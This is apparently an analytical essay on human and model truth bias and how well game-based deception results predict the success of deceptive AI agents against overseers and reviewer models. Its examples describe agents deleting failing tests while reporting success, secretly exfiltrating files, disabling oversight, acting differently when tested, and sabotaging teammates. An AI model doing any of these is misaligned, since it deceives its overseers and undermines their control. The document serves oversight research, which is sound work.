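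Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved the actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those where the automatic check was on. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own settings and another model graded the harm. Still, it suggests that people sometimes approve damaging actions in their own work too.

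The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, 13 times the rate for single commands. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with suspicion, since a user can turn down an honest and competent plan because she wants something else, but she still has to read it first. Users evidently do scrutinise Claude Code's proposals when the decision seems to be theirs to make. A plan also arrives only once, before the work begins, while permission requests keep interrupting the work.

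### People who doubt what they read

Psychologists call reluctance to rely on automated advice "algorithm aversion", and it tends to grow after people see the system make a mistake. They have also documented the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people value a computer's advice because it seems objective. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) describes both and tests them with 405 people in Poland. Each participant read four health claims, two true and two false, presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post.

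Participants did not trust ChatGPT more overall. On a five-point credibility scale, they rated true claims at about 3.1 or 3.2 in every format. They rated false claims at 2.17 in an article, 2.56 in a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 in an anonymous forum post. The conversational style, rather than any special faith in AI, may explain why false claims were more credible from ChatGPT than in an article. All three scores for false claims were below the middle of the scale, so participants tended to doubt these claims in every format.

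Much larger studies of news suggest that people are too doubtful. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people judged the accuracy of true and false news. People told the two apart well, rating true news as more accurate by more than one standard deviation on average. But they were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. Pfänder and Altay suggest that the truth-default may not apply to news, because many people already distrust journalists and social media.

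This is an exception to the idea that people are always too trusting. It is weaker evidence about overseers, because the researchers asked every participant to judge accuracy, and that question itself prompts suspicion. The studies don't show how often people scrolling through the news question its accuracy without being asked.

People can also notice an AI's mistakes without a warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that gave biased advice. Afterwards, 81.6% of those who had received no warning said they had noticed errors in its results, far more than the 8.6% in HAT-Lab. However, the researchers asked directly about errors, and participants had seen the AI's advice on a series of samples, whereas HAT-Lab users had a single task in which to notice each deception. People who know that a system makes mistakes may also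 fail to catch a particular one. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice, and so made more errors, tended to find the AI more helpful.

A general distrust of AI may not change what people do with a particular answer. On a scale from −5 to +5, the Greek teachers' average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03, and they rated the practice as slightly unethical. One asked whether an AI could know that a student had missed lessons through illness. Yet as a group, they corrected the unfair mark less when they thought an algorithm had given it.

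## Do language models also presume honesty when they are the opponents or reviewers?

The overseers discussed so far were all people, but language models now do some of this work. Anthropic had another model grade how much harm Claude Code had done in flagged sessions. Many deception games have no human players either, so comparing suspicious players with trusting overseers may mean comparing two models. Models may not trust or doubt as people do, but we can ask the same questions about them: whether a model raises the possibility of deception when nobody has mentioned it, and how well it tells lies from truths when somebody has.

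### How much models believe

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgments about whether statements were honest. People judged 59% to 64% of the statements honest, depending on the instructions, while the models judged 67% to 99% honest.

They also gave GPT-4 statements without asking about honesty, and it did not bring up deception. This is the closest that research on models comes to testing the truth-default, because the later studies below all ask for a verdict on honesty, which is itself a trigger for suspicion. But it's a single result from a model released in 2023.

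*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) gives more detailed results from that earlier work and calls the model GPT-3.5. Given a neutral question, the model judged 99.4% of statements honest and caught 1% of the lies. A prompt meant to arouse suspicion raised the share of lies caught to only 4.5%. But when the prompt gave the true proportion of lies, the model caught 44.7% of the lies, and its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 61%.

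Most of that gain came from a change in response bias. The model's discrimination, *d′*, works out at about 0.5 with the neutral question and 0.6 with the base rate, though the first figure is rough because the model made so few accusations. The model could apparently tell lies from truths a little with either prompt, but it almost never answered "lie" until the prompt gave the base rate.

### What a warning does to newer models

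Barkett and colleagues then tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. On average, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, judged 59% of the reviews honest, compared with 71% for the other models. The pattern held for the pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic but not for the pair from DeepSeek. With a neutral question, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 judged 92.5% of reviews honest, compared with 60% for its non-reasoning model V3.

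A second prompt warned that each text "might be deceptive or truthful". Three models responded to it in three different ways:

- OpenAI's o3 caught 75 of the 100 fake reviews, up from 59, and wrongly accused 26 honest reviewers instead of 25.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku caught 43 fakes, up from 33, but wrongly accused 26 honest reviewers instead of 8.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 barely changed, judging 93% of the reviews honest instead of 94.5%.

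The same sentence improved one model's performance, made another more accusatory and barely affected the third. Even o3's improvement may depend on the exact wording. When a third prompt said that half the reviews were fake, which ought to have raised at least as much suspicion, o3 caught only 60.

Barkett and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's pattern as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. That seems to be the wrong word, since no user had expressed an opinion about the reviews. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from truth bias, a readiness to believe what one reads. In its tests, models that gave in to pressure lost an average of 6.3 percentage points of accuracy, and reasoning models gave in about as much as others. A model reviewing code could accept a false report because nothing in it looked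 wrong, or it could find the fault and then withdraw its objection when the author insisted. A warning about lies is aimed at the first mistake and might not prevent the second.

Hotel reviews may also make models look better at detecting lies than they are. The honest reviews in this collection came from genuine sources, while researchers had people write the fake ones, so a model could separate them by differences unrelated to honesty. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspect that quirks like this explain much of the reported success at detecting lies from text. They had people argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even if it was factually correct. Some models that had done well on older collections did little better than chance on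 these arguments.

The language models, including the larger ones, called most of these arguments honest. When prompted to reason step by step, they leaned towards "deceptive" instead. In their explanations, they often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. A reviewer with this habit might well catch a coding agent that falsely claims the tests passed, provided it could run them. If the agent had deleted the failing tests and then reported that all tests passed, the reviewer would be more likely to accept the report, because it is true.

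### Seven theories of lying

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) is the largest test of how instructions change a model's judgments. It used 700 statements from five published collections, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews in which students denied cheating. Four models judged every statement under seven prompts, each describing one theory of deception. In half the runs, a search program also supplied six passages from the theory's literature. The models made 39,200 judgments in total.

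The models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as people in laboratory tests. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy (54.5% with them and 54.6% without). But the share of statements that the models judged honest ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%, depending on the theory. Four of the seven show the range:

| Theory in the prompt | Judged honest | Honest statements accepted | Lies caught | Accuracy |
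|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach (liars avoid details that someone could check) | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% |
| Details and complications (honest accounts contain more of both) | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| Interpersonal deception theory (liars adapt as the conversation goes on) | 58.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 50.9% |
| Truth-default theory (people believe unless something makes them doubt) | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% |

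A model with the verifiability prompt caught six times as many lies as one with the truth-default prompt, but it was slightly less accurate overall because it also rejected most of the honest statements. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when the evidence was poor, but no better evidence. Street similarly proposes that people fall back on general expectations when a statement provides little evidence.

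Raw accuracy overstates how well the truth-default prompt distinguishes lies from honest statements. The collection contained 416 honest statements and 284 lies, so a model that answered "honest" every time would have scored 59.4%, better than any of the seven theories. The truth-default prompt scored 57.9% by answering "honest" almost every time. Its *d′* is only about 0.08, while the top two theories in the table reach about 0.5. These values are approximate because they pool five very different collections. The choice of theory therefore made some difference to discrimination, but even a *d′* of 0.5 gives only about 60% accuracy in a balanced test. The choice had a much larger effect on response bias.

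Every prompt contained a theory, including those without the extra passages, so the experiment can't show how these models judge statements without one. In the runs without passages, the share of statements judged honest still ranged from 35% to 88%, so describing a theory in the prompt was enough to change the models' judgments.

Whether the models presumed honesty also depended on the type of statement. One prompt used the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that liars' emotions leak out. Without the extra passages, models with this prompt judged 83% of the hotel reviews honest, but only 25% of the denials in one set of cheating interviews, although 84% of those denials were true. Being questioned about cheating gives a speaker an obvious motive to lie, which is one of Levine's triggers, and the models seem to have reacted to it far too strongly.

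A reviewer model that makes this many false accusations would also have trouble getting people to act on its correct ones. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious lie-detecting AI. The more confident the AI was, the further people departed from its verdict, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying.

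### Games in which every player expects a liar

Costa and Vicente had ten models take turns as mafioso, detective and villager over 14,000 four-player games of Mafia. The prompt described Mafia as a game of "deception, logic, and hidden identities", explained how each side wins, and gave the number of players in each role.

Some models did poorly as villager even though they knew that one of the other two players was lying. xAI's Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time in that role, but Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. (Claude Sonnet 4 played Alice, the villager who leaned toward believing the detective and then voted her out.) Truth bias can't explain this failure, because believing one player meant disbelieving the other.

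Skill at lying did not go with skill at catching lies either. When Costa and Vicente tested each model as mafioso against the same set of opponents, Claude Sonnet 4 won 178 out of 500 games and Grok 3 Mini won 177, although the two differ greatly in how well they detect lies. A single win rate would have hidden that difference, which is a good reason to measure lying and detection separately.

A model's apparent skill at deception also depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.1 won 57 of 100 games as mafioso when GPT-4.1 Mini played both the detective and the villager, but only 15 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini played those roles. Speaking order mattered too, as mafiosos won 41% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35% overall.

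Some of Grok 3 Mini's success may come from understanding the game. A mafioso accused by the detective almost always accused the detective in return, so a villager could do well by trusting whoever accused the other first. A reviewer reading one agent's report has no such rule to use.

Costa and Vicente also tried replacing their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one. The ranking of models as deceivers changed considerably, with a correlation of only about 0.5 between the two prompts. But the short prompt still identified the game as Mafia, so even these players had reason to expect a liar.

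Kao and colleagues come a little closer to testing a reviewer, because the model that read their Mafia transcripts did not play in the games. It could only study what the players had written, much as an auditor studies an agent's logs. But it had to name two mafia members in every transcript, so it could never conclude that everyone was honest. The players also knew the rules and both sides' aims.

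The reader model improved as it saw more of a game. After one day of play, it correctly named at least one mafia member in 31% of the games between models, below the 38% expected from guessing. After three days, it did so in 69%. It rarely named both, doing so in 8% of transcripts from models and 13% of those from people, though guessing would have succeeded in only 2% or 3%.

These results are weak evidence that models deceive better than people. Kao and colleagues had 35 games between models and 28 between people, and counted each game once for every day it lasted, which gave 111 and 87 transcripts. Even if all the transcripts were independent, a gap as large as that between 52% and 59% would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

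The reader model's explanations show how an instruction to find liars can make innocent behaviour look guilty. In one game, the model accused a bystander named Ronny because he became defensive and tried to turn suspicion on others. Many honest players would do the same after several people voted against them.

### From a warned opponent to an unwarned reviewer

Suppose a developer asks a model to check whether another agent's change fixes a bug. The developer doesn't mention lying, and most such changes are presumably honest attempts. Grok 3 Mini's score as a villager is a poor guide to what this reviewer would do, because the Mafia prompt had already given the model a reason to be suspicious. Without such a prompt, the reviewer first has to recognize that the agent's account might be false.

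We can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from the game score. The same warning had very different effects on o3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1, and a change of theory moved the share of statements judged honest by 56 percentage points. A model that detects liars well in Mafia might accept nearly every report when it isn't told to look for liars, or it might be strict by default, and we can't tell which from its game score. The ability to notice that two accounts conflict could carry over, but only if the reviewer compares them.

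Another reason the experiments outside the games are indirect evidence is that the models had nothing to check the statements against. People wrote the statements, which were about hotels, friends, beliefs and cheating. A model reviewing code can often run the tests, as an engineer can, so it might catch many more false reports than these experiments suggest, even if it never considers that the other agent could be lying. But if it reads only the agent's summary, it has no more to go on than the models that judged the hotel reviews.

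## Do game results understate how easily an unsuspicious overseer is misled?

The argument that they do is short:

1. A model's opponents in a deception game consider that it may be lying.
2. People who oversee AI systems often don't.
3. Nobody catches a lie without considering that it might be one.
4. So a model's success rate in games is a lower bound on its success rate with overseers.

If a model gets 53% of its lies past players, that figure should be a lower bound for overseers, meaning that the model gets at least 53% of its lies past them, and probably far more.

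Research on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a claim truer when they have met it before, offers a parallel. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) reports that the effect is smaller in people who expect falsehoods. False claims outside the laboratory rarely come with a warning, so an experiment that warned its participants would understate how much repetition misleads people who get no warning.

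That inference works because the warned and unwarned people judge the same claims with the same information. Game players and overseers often have different information, so the argument about games also needs the unstated premise that overseers who consider deception are no better than players at recognising it. Levine gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that people detect lies much better when they can check facts than when they can only watch someone talk.

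### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is mostly sound. Every Mafia player knows from the rules that somebody is lying. In the Diplomacy games against Cicero, players had to mark each message they received as true or false, so they had to consider whether it was honest. Without the marking, players might not question many messages, even though they know that lying is allowed.

Few of HAT-Lab's users and Anthropic's testers noticed or stopped what their agents were doing, which supports the second premise. But people can accept an AI's work unchecked for more than one reason. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without checking. Some realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked. One became careful again when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Others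 knew at the time that they weren't checking, and one said, "It is more of a discipline problem."

A user who decides that checking isn't worth the time may well have considered that the work could be wrong. Street would add that an overseer who accepts a report may have judged it probably honest from experience with earlier reports, rather than believing it by default. The lie still gets through in both cases, so counting accepted lies exaggerates how often people fail to think of deception. Telling these people that AI systems sometimes lie might change nothing.

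The third premise is wrong as it stands, because an engineer can discover a false report while looking for ordinary mistakes. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The agent wasn't lying, and the programmers didn't have to suspect it of lying to find and fix 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

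A reviewer who looks for mistakes will catch a lie only if it leaves a mistake behind. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, copies a password file to an outside server, and reports that the bug fix was its only change. The code works and every test passes, so the engineer reviewing it has no reason to look at the network log unless she wonders whether the report leaves something out.

### A two-stage model

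The argument is easier to test with numbers. Let *s* be the chance that a person considers deception when she receives a lie, and *h* the chance that she recognises the lie once she does. If she never catches a lie without considering deception, then:

chance of catching a lie = *s* × *h*

The table applies this to three invented cases. The only figure from research is 0.47, the share of lies that people caught in the laboratory studies that Bond and DePaulo combined.

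| Who receives the lie | *s* | *h* | Lies caught | Lies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game player | 1 | 0.47 | 47% | 53% |
| Unwarned overseer with the same evidence as the player | 0.1 | 0.47 | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| Overseer with logs and tests | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% | 46% |

The unwarned overseer fits the lower-bound argument. She is as good a judge as the player but considers deception only one time in ten, so the model's success rate rises from 53% against the player to 95% against her. The overseer with logs and tests supports the opposite conclusion. She does not consider deception 40% of the time, but the same model still gets fewer lies past her than past the player.

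Records raise *h* by letting her separate true reports from false ones. They can also raise *s*, because a failed test or a strange log entry triggers suspicion. If she had the same records but still considered deception only one time in ten, she would catch 9% of lies.

The game result stops being a lower bound when the overseer's *s* × *h* exceeds the player's, which means when:

*s* > player's *h* ÷ overseer's *h*

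This assumes that the player always considers deception. With the figures in the table, the threshold is 0.47 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.52, so an overseer with good records has to consider deception for slightly more than half of the lies she receives to match the player. If her records are poorer and her *h* is 0.6, she has to consider it for 78% of them. If her evidence is no better than the player's, she can at best match the player.

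Routine checking, which can catch lies that she never considers, changes the formula. Let *r* be the chance that it exposes such a lie:

chance of catching a lie = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Suppose the overseer considers deception one time in ten and then catches 90% of lies, but her company also runs automatic tests that expose half of the lies told when she doesn't consider it. Together, she and the tests catch 0.09 + 0.45, which is again 54%. That is more than the game player catches, even though the overseer rarely considers deception.

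Multiplying an average *s* by an average *h* also probably understates the share of lies an overseer catches and hides how rarely she catches the polished ones, because the lies that arouse suspicion are probably the clumsier ones. Imagine that half of a model's lies are clumsy and half are polished. An overseer considers deception for 18% of the clumsy lies and recognises 70% of those. For the polished lies, the figures are 2% and 24%. The average *s* is 0.1 and the average *h* is 0.47, the same as for the unwarned overseer in the table, but she catches 6.5% of all the lies rather than 4.7%. She catches only about one in 200 of the polished lies.

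HAT-Lab offers some evidence that both stages matter. Li and colleagues report that interrupting users with an alert raised the share who noticed something wrong from 6% to 40% in a cover-letter task, where the result was easy to check, but only from 8% to 15% in a travel-booking task, where it was harder to check.

### How much records help in practice

An *h* of 0.9 may be too high for a real overseer with records. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied had everything they needed to find the defects but missed most of them. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it. Their success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It rose with self-rated skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these groups had only six and seven people.

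The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that difference may be the time it took to fix the defect. Those who missed a defect usually didn't know that their checking had been inadequate. In 34 of 43 such cases, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A result of 39% could come from a failure at either stage. The programmers might have looked for a hidden defect in 43% of the tasks and found it in 90% of those. Or they might have looked in nearly every task and found it in fewer than half. Reminders to check would help in the first case, while better tests would help in the second.

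These defects also stayed where the researchers had put them, whereas a deceptive agent that can edit the tests or write the logs may be able to make the records agree with its story. An overseer who relies on records that the agent controls has little more evidence than the Mafia player. The third row of the table therefore describes an overseer who knows how to read the records and gets them from a source the agent can't alter.

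Game results don't set a general lower bound on how easily overseers are misled, because some overseers can check what they're told. A model that fools most players might fail to fool a bank that reconciles every payment automatically. But a company can't conclude that its overseers are harder to mislead than game players merely because it keeps logs.

### Many reports, one reviewer

A Mafia game lasts minutes, while an engineer may read reports from the same agent for months. Suppose she has a 5% chance of catching each lie. If the reviews are independent, the chance that she catches at least one of 50 lies is:

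1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Repeated review seems reassuring, since a single discovered lie may be enough to make the overseer distrust everything else the agent has told her. But the reviews are unlikely to be independent when the same person does them all, because if she misses one lie, she may be more likely to miss the next.

If one of ten overseers considers deception every time and recognises half of the lies, and the other nine never consider it, they catch 5% of lies on average, the same as before. After 50 lies each, the suspicious overseer has almost certainly caught at least one, and the other nine have caught none. The chance that a randomly chosen overseer has caught a lie is then about 10%, rather than 92%. A company that measured only the average would not know which situation it was in.

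An overseer's wariness can also change from one task to the next. In the programming study, the agent sometimes made an obvious error that caused the supplied checks to fail. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants found it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they found it in only 1 of 11. The difference was statistically significant in every test Dissanayake and colleagues ran on it.

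That might mean suspicion lasts for about one task, but the sample is too small to rely on. The 11 cases came from six people, and one success in 11 (9%) is compatible with a true rate of about 40%. Participants found 39% of hidden defects when they had not yet seen an obvious error in that round. If suspicion had only worn off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%.

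Experience can also make people better reviewers. The participants found 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work turned out. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but discovering one lie is also a strong trigger for suspicion. An engineer who has caught one will probably look for more, which should raise her chance of catching the next. Without such a trigger, someone who has never considered deception will probably go on not considering it, so repeated reviews are not independent chances to catch a lie.

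False alarms accumulate too. An overseer who wrongly flags 1% of honest reports has a 39% chance of flagging at least one in 50 honest reports. If she flags 5% of all reports at random, she has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 lies, and the same chance of falsely accusing an honest agent that sends 50 reports.

Repetition is more useful when a reviewer compares reports with each other. Musaffar and colleagues used records of a 25-round trivia game in which three people played with an AI teammate. The AI helped for ten rounds and then tried to make the team do worse. Language models judged whether the AI was working against the team, using the players' conversation, choices and trust in each other, but not the questions or answers. Every model without special training called every round harmless when judging one round at a time, so repeating the review would have caught nothing.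 OpenAI's o3 was right 82% of the time when it saw ten rounds together, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those models had instructions to look for hostile behaviour, so the result concerns only the second stage, recognising deception after considering that it might be there. It suggests that an engineer might see a pattern across a month of reports that she would miss in any one of them, but she would still need a reason to reread them together.

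An overseer that eventually catches an agent lying may catch it too late. If the agent's first lie hides the deletion of a customer database, catching a later lie won't bring the data back.

### What else differs between a game and a job

A win rate isn't a lower bound on successful deception, because players can also win without deceiving anyone. Cicero won most of its Diplomacy games even though people ignored most of its advice. A model can also deceive well and lose, for example by convincing everyone of its innocence and then making a bad move. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording which lies people believed. Without that record, they can't infer anything about overseers from a win rate, even a very high one.

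The stakes are also different, since a player who believes a lie only loses a game, while an overseer may lose her company's money. If higher stakes make people check more carefully, games could overstate how easily a model misleads overseers. Some users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues did describe being more careful when the stakes were higher. One would not directly use an AI's output for high-priority work, but readily accepted it when little depended on it. However, high stakes can make people careful only if they connect those stakes with the task in front of them. HAT-Lab's users rarely noticed anything wrong, even in the task they rated most serious.

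The rules of a game also give a model permission to lie. A model that lies fluently as a mafioso might never lie about a bug fix, so its game score measures how well it can lie, not how inclined it is to do so. The same caution applies to some laboratory tests of deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, and then made false statements about doing so when confronted. Their behavior is good evidence that they can deceive, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work.

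The lower-bound argument survives this objection if it is only about lies that a model actually tells. How often an overseer ends up misled depends on both quantities:

share of reports that mislead = share that are lies × share of lies that succeed

Suppose a model lies in one report in 1,000, and an unsuspicious engineer believes 95% of its lies. It misleads her about once in every 1,050 reports. Another model lies in one report in ten, and a careful engineer believes 46% of its lies. It misleads her about once in every 22 reports. The careful engineer is less likely to believe any given lie, but she is misled far more often because her model lies 100 times as often.

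A game may also be a poor guide to a model's inclination to deceive, because a model can easily tell a game of Mafia from ordinary work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models are starting to show reliably in experiments that they can use information about their own situation. This ability allows a model to behave differently in a test than in real use.

In games the AI is often an opponent, which favours the lower-bound argument. The Diplomacy players whom Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other, and took its advice about half as often. If people resist an AI because it is their opponent, its influence in a game will understate its influence over people who have asked for its help. Overseers also know that they are dealing with an AI, so if they trust it more, the reason would have to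 be its different role. The Diplomacy experiment can't show how much the role matters, because Cicero was a rival in every game.

### Why the published rates can't be subtracted

Subtracting one published detection rate from another is an unreliable way to measure the effect of trust, because the result depends heavily on which studies are compared. HAT-Lab's users noticed something wrong only 8.6% of the time when their sole warning was a general notice at the start. People in laboratory tests caught 47% of lies, so trust seems to lower detection by about 38 percentage points. But Diplomacy players, who also expected lies, caught only 11.1% of those that other people told them, and comparing HAT-Lab's users with them puts the effect at 2.5 points.

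*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a study of people talking with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, reports a lower rate than any of these. The table shows how much the studies differ in what people could miss and what counted as catching it.

| People | What they could miss | What counted as catching it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy players | Lies told by other people | Marking the message as a lie | 11.1% |
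| HAT-Lab users who got only the opening notice | Harmful or misleading work by a compromised agent | Answering "yes" or "unsure" when asked later about anything unusual | 8.6% |
| Claude Code testers | A dangerous command | Refusing permission | 13.6% |
| Unwarned chatbot users | Manipulative messages | Clicking a flag | 3.7% |
| Programmers | Hidden defects in code | Fixing the code | 39% |

Clicking a flag is quick, but a person has to think of doing it. Answering a question later takes no initiative, and fixing a defect takes skill. The same person could therefore produce very different rates on these measures while being equally suspicious. The share of bad cases also varied, from about 2% of the Diplomacy messages to all of the HAT-Lab tasks.

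The Diplomacy players wrongly suspected 7.0% of honest messages, so their 11.1% detection rate is only a little better than random suspicion. HAT-Lab has no false-alarm rate because it had no honest agents. Its 8.6% may consist partly of guesses that can't be corrected for, so it shouldn't be subtracted from a rate that can be corrected.

The lies also came from different sources. Students denying that they had cheated, Diplomacy players planning an attack and agents following an attacker's hidden instructions don't lie equally well. Any difference between the rates could come from the lies, the people or the available evidence, but subtracting one rate from another attributes all of it to trust.

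### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to show the same lies to people who expect them and people who don't. No published study seems to have done this with an AI system while also varying what people could check, though several have done part of it.

*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2008) tested professionals who made decisions using manipulated data. Ordinary classroom training did not make them more alert to manipulation. Warnings that the data might be poor raised detection, and warnings combined with training just before the task raised it further but also produced more false alarms. The best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data. The design is close to what this question needs, but the professionals were reading figures in a database, with no system to explain the figures or vouch for them.

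In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants completed three cybersecurity tasks with a helpful chatbot and then two with a chatbot trained to give incorrect advice. They learned about the switch only afterwards. The good advice at the start makes this a realistic test of an unwarned overseer, who has usually received honest reports in the past. But every participant went through the same sequence, so the study had no warned group for comparison.

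The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues comes closest. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In 10 of its 28 messages, the chatbot followed a script for manipulating the user. In one, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than another hotel. In others, it flattered the user or claimed to have human memories. Thirty people received no warning, 60 first read a briefing on the kinds of manipulation, and 60 saw alerts during the conversation.

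People without a warning flagged 3.7% of the manipulative messages, or about 11 out of 300. Those warned by the briefing flagged about 10%, so they still missed about nine in ten. They also followed the chatbot's suggestions less often, about 60% of the time compared with 72%. Both differences are in the direction the lower-bound argument predicts, but neither was statistically significant.

Participants often resisted manipulation without flagging it. One group saw alerts that they could dismiss, and they followed only 54% of the suggestions, clearly fewer than the unwarned group. Yet they flagged just 4.3% of the manipulative messages. They may have seen no point in flagging a message that the software had already flagged. Anyone counting only flags would have concluded that these alerts did nothing.

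The study has other limits as a test of the argument. Everyone could see the flag button, which hinted that some messages might deserve a flag. Flattery and one-sided praise aren't quite lies. No group had an honest chatbot, so some of the people who followed a suggestion might have done the same without any manipulation. All participants saw the same share of manipulative messages and had the same opportunity to check them.

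A better experiment could use one model and one task, such as reviewing a coding agent's reports on bug fixes. Every group would read the same reports. Some would be honest and correct, some would contain honest errors, and some would be lies that the researchers had instructed the model to tell. Half of the participants would learn beforehand that the agent sometimes lies, and the other half would hear only about the job. Half of each group would have logs and tests that the agent could not alter, and the rest would have only its reports. The two-stage model, with the same invented values as before, gives these predictions for the share of lies caught:

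| | Reports only | Reports, logs and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 47% | 90% |
| Unwarned | 4.7% | 54% |

Comparing warned and unwarned people who have the same evidence would show the effect of suspicion. But the lower-bound argument depends on comparing warned people who have only the reports, like game players, with unwarned people who have logs and tests, like many overseers. If the unwarned people caught more lies, the game result would not be a lower bound on how easily such overseers are misled.

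The researchers should repeat this with different shares of lies. They could use 2%, as in the messages between Diplomacy players, and 7%, the share Serota and colleagues found in everyday communication. A version with 50% would connect the results to the laboratory tests.

They would also need to avoid asking the unwarned participants about honesty, since the question would make them think of lies. They could instead ask, before and after each report, how likely the bug is to be fixed. The change would show how far the report moved the reader's belief. A general comment box would let participants mention a suspected lie without a prompt, and the honest reports would supply the false-alarm rate. The researchers would wait until the end to ask whether participants had ever wondered if the agent was lying, and about which reports. The answers would give a rough estimate of *s*, though people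 may forget a passing doubt or claim one they never had.

Such a study could be small if suspicion has a large effect, but it would need many participants if the diagonal comparison is close. The researchers would need fewer than 20 lies in each group to tell 47% from 4.7% reliably, but about 800 to tell 47% from 54%. If 2% of reports are lies, someone who reads 50 reports would see only one lie on average, so the second comparison would need about 800 people in each group.

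Telling each person more lies would reduce the number of participants needed, but anyone in the unwarned group who discovered a lie would no longer be unwarned. The first lie each unwarned participant reads is therefore the best evidence for that group, and the researchers should report those results separately.

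## How can overseers be made suspicious enough without rejecting honest reports?

The simplest way to make an overseer more suspicious is to tell her that AI systems sometimes lie, but the laboratory experiments showed that a warning mostly makes people say "lie" more often. When lies are rare, nearly all the extra accusations are against honest reports.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 reports from coding agents, and five of the reports are deceptive. The hit rates and false-alarm rates in this table are assumptions, chosen so that her ability to tell deceptive reports from honest ones, *d′*, is about 1.2 in both rows. The warning changes only how readily she flags a report.

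| | Assumed hit rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Lies flagged | Honest reports flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20% | 2% | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| After the warning | 60% | 17% | 3 | 169 | 1.7% |

If she rejected every report she flagged, the warning would stop two more lies and send back 149 more honest reports. If she instead spent 20 minutes checking each flagged report, the warning would increase her checking time from 7 hours to 57, or about 25 extra hours for each extra lie caught. That is too much time if the damage from a lie takes ten hours to repair, but worthwhile if a lie would lose the company its customer database.

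The extra work could also make the warning less effective over time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, lists how harmful overseers think errors are and how burdensome they think interventions are as factors in how they interpret what they see. A reviewer who has just checked 172 reports and found 169 of them honest has learned that flagging creates a lot of work and is usually unnecessary.

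### What the warnings in HAT-Lab did

HAT-Lab also tested two warnings stronger than the single notice at the start. One was a small icon and reminder beside each of the agent's answers, and the other was an alert that users had to acknowledge before continuing. Users perceived something wrong 8.6% of the time with the notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert.

Li and colleagues conclude that a good warning interrupts people. Both stronger warnings did better than the notice, but the small gap between the reminder and the alert could be chance. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. Because every task contained an attack, users never saw it go off over honest work, an advantage a real alert would lack. Even so, users who got the alert noticed nothing three times out of four.

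The alert helped much more with cover letters than with travel bookings. In the cover letter, the agent had written "Universität" for "University", which anyone could see by rereading the letter. In the travel task, it had added ten dollars to a rival firm's fare, and users would have needed to know the true fare to notice. The alert's effect also differed between two other tasks. It raised the share of users who noticed something from about 10% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9% to 15% in an email task, where the agent leaked personal information and deleted the evidence.

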